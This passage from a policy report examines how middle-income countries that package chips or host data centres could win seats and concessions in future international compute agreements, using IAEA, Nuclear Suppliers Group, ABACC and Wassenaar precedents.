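Southeast Asian countries compete for the same factories and data centres, so a joint export ban would be very hard to sustain. Joint enforcement has better prospects. If Malaysia checks shipments carefully and Thailand does not, smugglers can move to Thailand, and Washington gains little from Malaysia's work. If Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore kept compatible registries of accelerators and shared customs records, smugglers would have fewer places to go. The four governments' joint efforts could then be worth more to the United States than their separate ones, and none of them would have to make threats.

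The four could try this without the agreement of all ASEAN members. They could jointly ask for a published standard for leaving the list and offer shared records in return. Washington might still prefer to deal with them one at a time, and Singapore might expect to get off the list sooner alone because it has a better customs service and is part of Pax Silica.

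## Gaining a seat in international agreements on compute

No international agreement limits or monitors compute yet, so no country that packages chips or hosts data centres has been able to bargain for a vote in one. The closest precedent is nuclear energy, where governments also wanted to spread a useful technology while controlling a few scarce inputs. India, Brazil and South Africa used their nuclear programmes and uranium to claim regular seats on the board that oversees inspections. Those seats gave them little say over who could buy nuclear technology, because the main exporters decided that in a separate group.

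### Seats for the most advanced nuclear countries

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Every member attends its General Conference, but a much smaller Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions, including approving inspection agreements. The General Conference elects part of the Board, and the outgoing Board designates the rest each year from the countries that are "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". Under the IAEA's statute, that technology includes the production of source materials, mainly natural uranium and thorium.

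*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces how governments negotiated these seats. The original statute reserved places for the five most advanced members and for the most advanced member in any of eight regions not represented among those five. In 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and Canada took the top five places. Brazil got the seat for Latin America, South Africa the seat for Africa and the Middle East, and India the seat for South Asia.

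India had helped write this rule. Twelve countries worked on the draft in 1956, and India was the first to suggest dividing the world into eight regions. Its delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would recreate colonialism in the atomic age. The regional rule gave India a seat without requiring it to outrank Britain or France.

South Africa's diplomats secured the phrase about source materials. *Into the Cold War* (Möser, 2024), drawing on the work of the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, explains that other countries were unlikely to elect an apartheid government, but South Africa could expect the Board to designate it almost permanently if uranium production counted as a sign of nuclear advancement.

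A compute treaty could contain a similar phrase, such as "most advanced in AI hardware, including packaging and server assembly". If the treaty used the IAEA's regions, India would probably get the South Asian seat. Mexico would have to compete with Brazil, and Malaysia with Singapore and Australia.

Brazil also had a rival in Argentina, which challenged its designation for the third time in 1962. The Board asked three experts to decide which country was more advanced, but they found too little evidence to choose, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*. The two governments had meanwhile agreed to take turns in the designated seat. Whichever country was not in it would hold one of Latin America's elected seats, so both could stay on the Board. Mexico objected because this left fewer places for everyone else.

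South Africa lost its seat on the IAEA Board in 1977. It had protested in the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976) that the Board could consider only nuclear technology, source materials and geography when designating members. The Board still voted by 19 to 13 to designate Egypt, which had a modest nuclear programme and produced no uranium. South Africa regained the seat in 1995, after apartheid had ended and it had dismantled its nuclear weapons. A technical formula can therefore protect an unpopular member for a long time, but a determined majority can still remove that member.

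West Germany and Italy made a different argument, which might suit countries that host data centres. In the late 1960s they expected the new Non-Proliferation Treaty to bring inspectors into their entire nuclear industries. Both argued that bearing so much of the inspection burden entitled them to permanent seats. In 1970 the General Conference approved an Italian plan that raised the number of top places from five to nine, despite Soviet opposition. Malaysia could make the same case if inspectors would spend much of their time in Johor.

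Countries that missed the early negotiations have found it much harder to get a seat on the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Members agreed to a designated seat for China in 1984 without any discussion in the Board, but most others have waited decades for more elected seats. A 1999 amendment would expand the Board from 35 to 43 seats once two thirds of the IAEA's members accept it. By 2025, 68 of the required 120 had done so. If two more accepted it each year and no new members joined, it would take effect in about 2051. The share of members with a seat on the Board has fallen from 38% in 1957 to about 19%.

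Even standing for election can be difficult. A country cannot hold an elected seat unless it belongs to a regional group, and Kazakhstan spent about 30 years trying to join one. It succeeded only after threatening to run against the Philippines in 2025. A middle-income country would therefore do better to get its seat written into the founding text of a compute treaty than to rely on a later amendment.

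### How India got nuclear supplies without a vote

India's seat on the IAEA's Board did not protect its nuclear supplies. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union responded by organising the main exporters into what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met, privately, in London in 1975. India was still on the Board, but the exporters were now using a separate group to write the rules that mattered most to it.

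Developing countries complained that these rules conflicted with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised its members the "fullest possible exchange" of civilian nuclear technology. The exporters kept restricting enrichment and reprocessing technology, and in 1978 the United States passed a law that required it to renegotiate almost all its existing nuclear cooperation agreements. Exporters could easily interpret a general right to technology narrowly, so a country that wants access to chips from a compute treaty should ask for something specific, such as a number of chips or a deadline for licence decisions.

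By the early 1990s the group's members had agreed to supply only countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear sites, with an exemption for the five official nuclear powers. India would not open its weapons programme to inspectors, so it built most of its own reactors. But it did not have enough uranium to run them at full power.

In July 2005 India and the United States agreed to end this isolation. India promised to separate its civilian and military sites, let the IAEA inspect 14 of its 22 power reactors, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and match the exporters' controls.

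India's vote on the IAEA's Board became part of the bargain. In early 2006 the American ambassador warned publicly that Congress might reject the deal if India did not vote against Iran over its nuclear programme. India voted to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council. A seat can therefore give a country something to trade, but it can also force it to take sides in a dispute it would rather avoid.

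The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked India's exemption. The group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) confirms that members adopted the exemption by consensus after discussing an American draft. Brazil and Argentina took part, so each had a veto over India's access, while India had none. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the exemption, complained of "strong-arm pressure" by the United States on six governments that had objected.

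India also got favourable wording. Some members had wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested another weapon, but the final text did not directly mention future tests, according to Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008).

India's prime minister called the decision to exempt India a recognition of its record on proliferation and its "advanced nuclear technology" (Singh, 2008, *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*). The technology mattered because it gave India reactors that it could offer to open to inspectors. But Pakistan, which also had reactors and nuclear weapons, asked for a similar exemption and did not get one. Pakistan's leading weapons scientist had sold nuclear technology abroad. The United States also wanted India as a partner against China, and American sponsorship was probably decisive.

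The exemption gave India access to fuel and reactors but no vote. The group's chair consults India about rule changes, but India cannot block them. India applied for full membership in 2016, but China has prevented the consensus needed to admit it.

### How Brazil and Argentina inspected each other

Brazil and Argentina got more control over their own inspections than India did. Both had secretly learned to enrich uranium by the 1980s, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory. Their presidents began visiting each other's enrichment sites in 1987. In July 1991 the two governments created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

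ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Each country appoints two of the four members of the commission that runs the agency. In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC signed a joint agreement with the IAEA, under which the IAEA also inspects and reaches its own conclusions, but coordinates with ABACC to avoid duplicating work.

Western Europe had set a precedent for this. During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members of Euratom, the European nuclear organisation, wanted to keep their own inspections. The Soviet Union objected that this would let a small group of NATO countries inspect itself. Euratom's non-nuclear members eventually accepted IAEA inspections but won the right to negotiate the terms together.

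ABACC later helped its members with export rules too. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its conditions for selling enrichment technology. Buyers would normally have to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that Brazil and Argentina had not signed. The group agreed to accept a regional inspection system instead for the time being. Brazil and Argentina could cite ABACC as a working example, and they also had a veto because both had joined the group by then.

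Brazil also negotiated over what inspectors could see. In 2004 it refused to show the IAEA the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, arguing that it needed to protect its technology. The two sides agreed that inspectors could check the uranium going in and out, and some of the pipes and valves, while panels hid most of the machines. Data centre operators might want a similar arrangement, since inspectors could verify the number of chips and how heavily customers use them without seeing the customers' models.

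Malaysia and Thailand could copy ABACC by having their officials inspect each other's data centres. The two countries compete for the same investment, so each would have some reason to report the other's failures. They would also have a reason to collect commercial secrets, which might lead operators to insist on mixed teams.

The main difference is that Brazil and Argentina had their own enrichment plants, which outsiders badly wanted to inspect. Southeast Asian data centres depend on imported chips, so the United States can make its own inspections a condition of supply. A regional agency would therefore be much more useful if Washington promised in advance to accept its findings.

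### Votes in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international group for controls on conventional weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its 42 members maintain shared lists of goods to control, but each member decides whether to approve a particular export. Adding an item requires consensus, so any member can block it.

Of the eight countries this report focuses on, only India and Mexico are members. Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia, the Philippines and Brazil are not, and neither is China. The other middle-income members are Argentina, South Africa, Türkiye and Ukraine. To join, a country must produce or export relevant goods and have effective export controls, and every existing member must agree to admit it. Malaysia would therefore need the approval of both the United States and Russia.

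The veto has had little effect on chip controls. The United States created its category for AI accelerators alone in October 2022, and it negotiated the restrictions on chipmaking equipment with the Netherlands and Japan. Russia, a Wassenaar member, could have blocked new controls after it invaded Ukraine that year. In 2024 the United States and several allies instead adopted matching national controls on quantum computers and other advanced technology.

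The participation constraint from earlier shows how much this reduces the value of a vote. A member can demand at most the difference between what the others gain from an agreement that includes it and what they could get without it. Suppose Washington values a control at 100 if all 42 members adopt it and at 95 if only the important producers do. India or Mexico could then get concessions worth at most 5 for its consent. That limit would be much higher for a product that India or Mexico made and few others did.

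Wassenaar membership was one of the reasons the United States moved India to a better export-control country group in 2018. India earned this by showing that it controlled its exports, not by using its vote. Indonesia or Malaysia could get some of the same credit by adopting the Wassenaar lists without joining.

### What inspectors of compute would look at

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adapts the nuclear non-proliferation system to chips. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for the most advanced AI, monitor whether countries met them, and help spread the benefits. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the best chips to countries that failed to meet the agency's standards.

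Belfield would begin with a registry of advanced chips, which could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would later randomly check suppliers, from chip factories to data centres. Last, inspectors would visit data centres, but only those with the largest clusters. They might examine randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with their monitoring features.

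Participating states would apply the export restrictions, but their influence would be very unequal. The agreement needs active participation only from the main suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield counts this as an advantage, since many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. It is a disadvantage for Malaysia or Mexico, because the suppliers could start without them and a country that refused to join would lose its supply of chips.

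Such a country might get more by questioning the agreement's fairness. Belfield accepts that critics could attack it, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not. This kind of objection changed the text during the nuclear negotiations. Fischer finds that by mid-1968 the United States and the Soviet Union had largely accepted the demands of countries without nuclear weapons. But that treaty was useful only if those countries joined, because it was meant to prevent them from developing nuclear weapons, whereas a chip agreement could restrict a country that hadn't signed it.

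*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts from a different situation, in which the United States and China have made a deal and each wants to catch the other cheating. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no chips were removed. They would also monitor chip factories and the supply chain so that new chips could not go missing before they were counted.

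Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make this easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose cooperation is essential. This weakens a host's bargaining power. Distributed training, which lets several data centres train one model together, has the opposite effect. They suggest that inspectors might need to monitor sites with only a few thousand chips.

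Suppose an agreement banned training a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, a common regulatory threshold when Belfield wrote, which the largest models have since passed. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, and an efficient training run might use 40% of that. The number of chips needed to reach the limit in 100 days is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6}} \approx 29{,}000$$

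where $8.64 \times 10^{6}$ is the number of seconds in 100 days. A single 100-megawatt data centre in Johor could hold more than twice that many. Six sites with 5,000 chips each could also do it if they worked together efficiently. An agreement that ignored medium-sized hosts would therefore leave a large gap, and its sponsors would have a reason to pay those hosts to join.

Server plants in Mexico would also be a convenient place to install and check one of the mechanisms that Scher and Thiergart describe, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, checks what it is doing and resists tampering. They think one version could be ready in less than two years and that engineers could add it to existing chips. The Mexican government could offer to certify the work and ask for a place on the body that sets the technical standards. But the plants' owners and customers could also arrange the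 work without the government.

A neutral country might host a data centre that both powers trust. An inspector could rerun part of a declared training job there to confirm that the declaration was accurate. Each power would have to believe that the host would not let the other steal its models. India or Malaysia might be politically acceptable hosts, but meeting the security requirements would be very hard.

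### What a host or manufacturer could ask for

Middle powers could also act together instead of waiting for an invitation, as Brookings and guywj propose. Both proposals are mainly about technology and access, so the table below makes two choices about governance. It uses Brookings' supermajority rule for votes, and it assumes that a coalition would also inspect its members' shared data centres.

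The last column gives rough judgements of what a packaging or hosting country could realistically demand for its consent.

| Agreement | What inspectors would check | Who would decide | What such a country could demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's AI agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Chip suppliers; the largest data centres | Participating states, with chip producers having the most influence | A published standard and guaranteed exports if it complies |
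| US–China deal of the kind Scher and Thiergart consider | Data centres, including some smaller ones; chip factories and supply chains | The United States and China | Chips or money for admitting inspectors; local staff on inspection teams |
| Middle-power coalition | Members' shared data centres | Members, with a supermajority for large decisions | A fixed share of computing capacity in return for land and power |
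| Regional agency modelled on ABACC | Members' data centres and server plants | Member governments equally | American acceptance of the agency's inspections |

Countries that host compute have the strongest claim to a seat because inspectors need to enter their territory. A country that packages chips has a weaker claim, at least until it handles a large share of AI accelerators. Malaysia's conventional packaging plants, for example, mostly process chips that a compute agreement would not cover.

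Middle-income countries may find it easier to get help using the technology than to get a vote, but the help may be small. By 1981, the IAEA's assistance to developing countries had grown to about $24 million a year, spread across many countries. If a compute agency funded its assistance through voluntary donations, members could receive training courses instead of accelerators.

### Where talks stood in early December 2026

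The United States and China are discussing AI mostly without other countries. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026 the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account emphasised keeping AI under human control.

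The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The two governments are therefore far from announcing an agreement that would count chips. A channel for incidents could still matter to countries like Malaysia, because an incident might involve a data centre on their territory.

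Any UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue covers only non-military AI and has no authority over chip exports. It produces a summary written by its co-chairs rather than a binding agreement.

The General Assembly also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts. It approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. A majority that large would easily have won on the IAEA's Board, but it can't make Washington approve a licence. Middle-income countries could get a common definition of fair access from the UN and use it in negotiations elsewhere.

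India made access to compute one of the themes of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, supported the final declaration, which referred to a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, meant to widen access to basic AI resources. The charter is voluntary, which helps explain why both powers could accept it, and it did not commit any country to supply a particular number of chips.

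India made the firmest compute commitment at the summit. Its technology minister said India would add 20,000 accelerators to the 38,000 already available through its national programme. These accelerators are for Indian users, so they do little for Indonesia or Brazil.

At the summit, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked for donations to a $3 billion global fund for AI skills, data and computing power in developing countries, but announced none. Even if all $3 billion went to accelerators at $30,000 each, the fund would buy only 100,000, twice as many as the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single capped country.

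### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Chips lose value much faster than nuclear materials. Uranium in the ground remains useful for decades, and a country can stockpile reactor fuel for years. If new chips improve by 40% a year, a chip bought today will in three years have 36% of the performance of a new one. Belfield expects this to make a chip agreement easier to enforce, because a country that breaks the rules soon falls behind without new chips.

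It also makes a host's position less secure. India could keep running its own reactors during the nuclear embargo, though below full power, whereas a data centre without new chips would lose its customers within a few years. But chip suppliers would also have to keep delivering new chips regularly. If Washington failed to deliver the chips it had promised in exchange for inspections, the host could stop admitting inspectors before its next upgrade.

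A country can also lose its packaging plants more easily than its uranium deposits. Costa Rica's position in chip packaging changed within a year when Intel moved its production lines to Asia, whereas South Africa's claim to be a major uranium producer did not depend on a foreign company's plans. A country that wants a seat because of its factories should therefore ask for a fixed term of several years. If seats were designated annually, as on the IAEA's Board, the country could lose its seat because of one company's decision.

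Another difference is that private companies own most AI chips, whereas governments or closely regulated utilities ran most of the nuclear plants that the IAEA first inspected. The United States can get information about an American-run data centre in Malaysia from the company itself. In a US–China deal, Washington could order American companies to report on all their sites without consulting the host governments.

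China would probably not rely on those reports alone. The estimates of Richardson and colleagues imply that around 22% of the world's compute is American-run but located outside the United States. Even if that figure is rough, it is far too much for China to ignore. The United States would have similar doubts about the Chinese companies that rent capacity in Southeast Asia.

The United States and China could still negotiate the main terms alone, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Those limits were verified mostly with satellites, which did not need anyone's permission. Satellite images can show where a large data centre is, but not how many chips are inside or what they are being used for. Chinese inspectors who wanted to check an American-run data centre in Johor would need Malaysia's permission to enter the country. Malaysia could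 ask for a guaranteed number of chips in return, but if it asked for too much, the American company could build its next data centre elsewhere.
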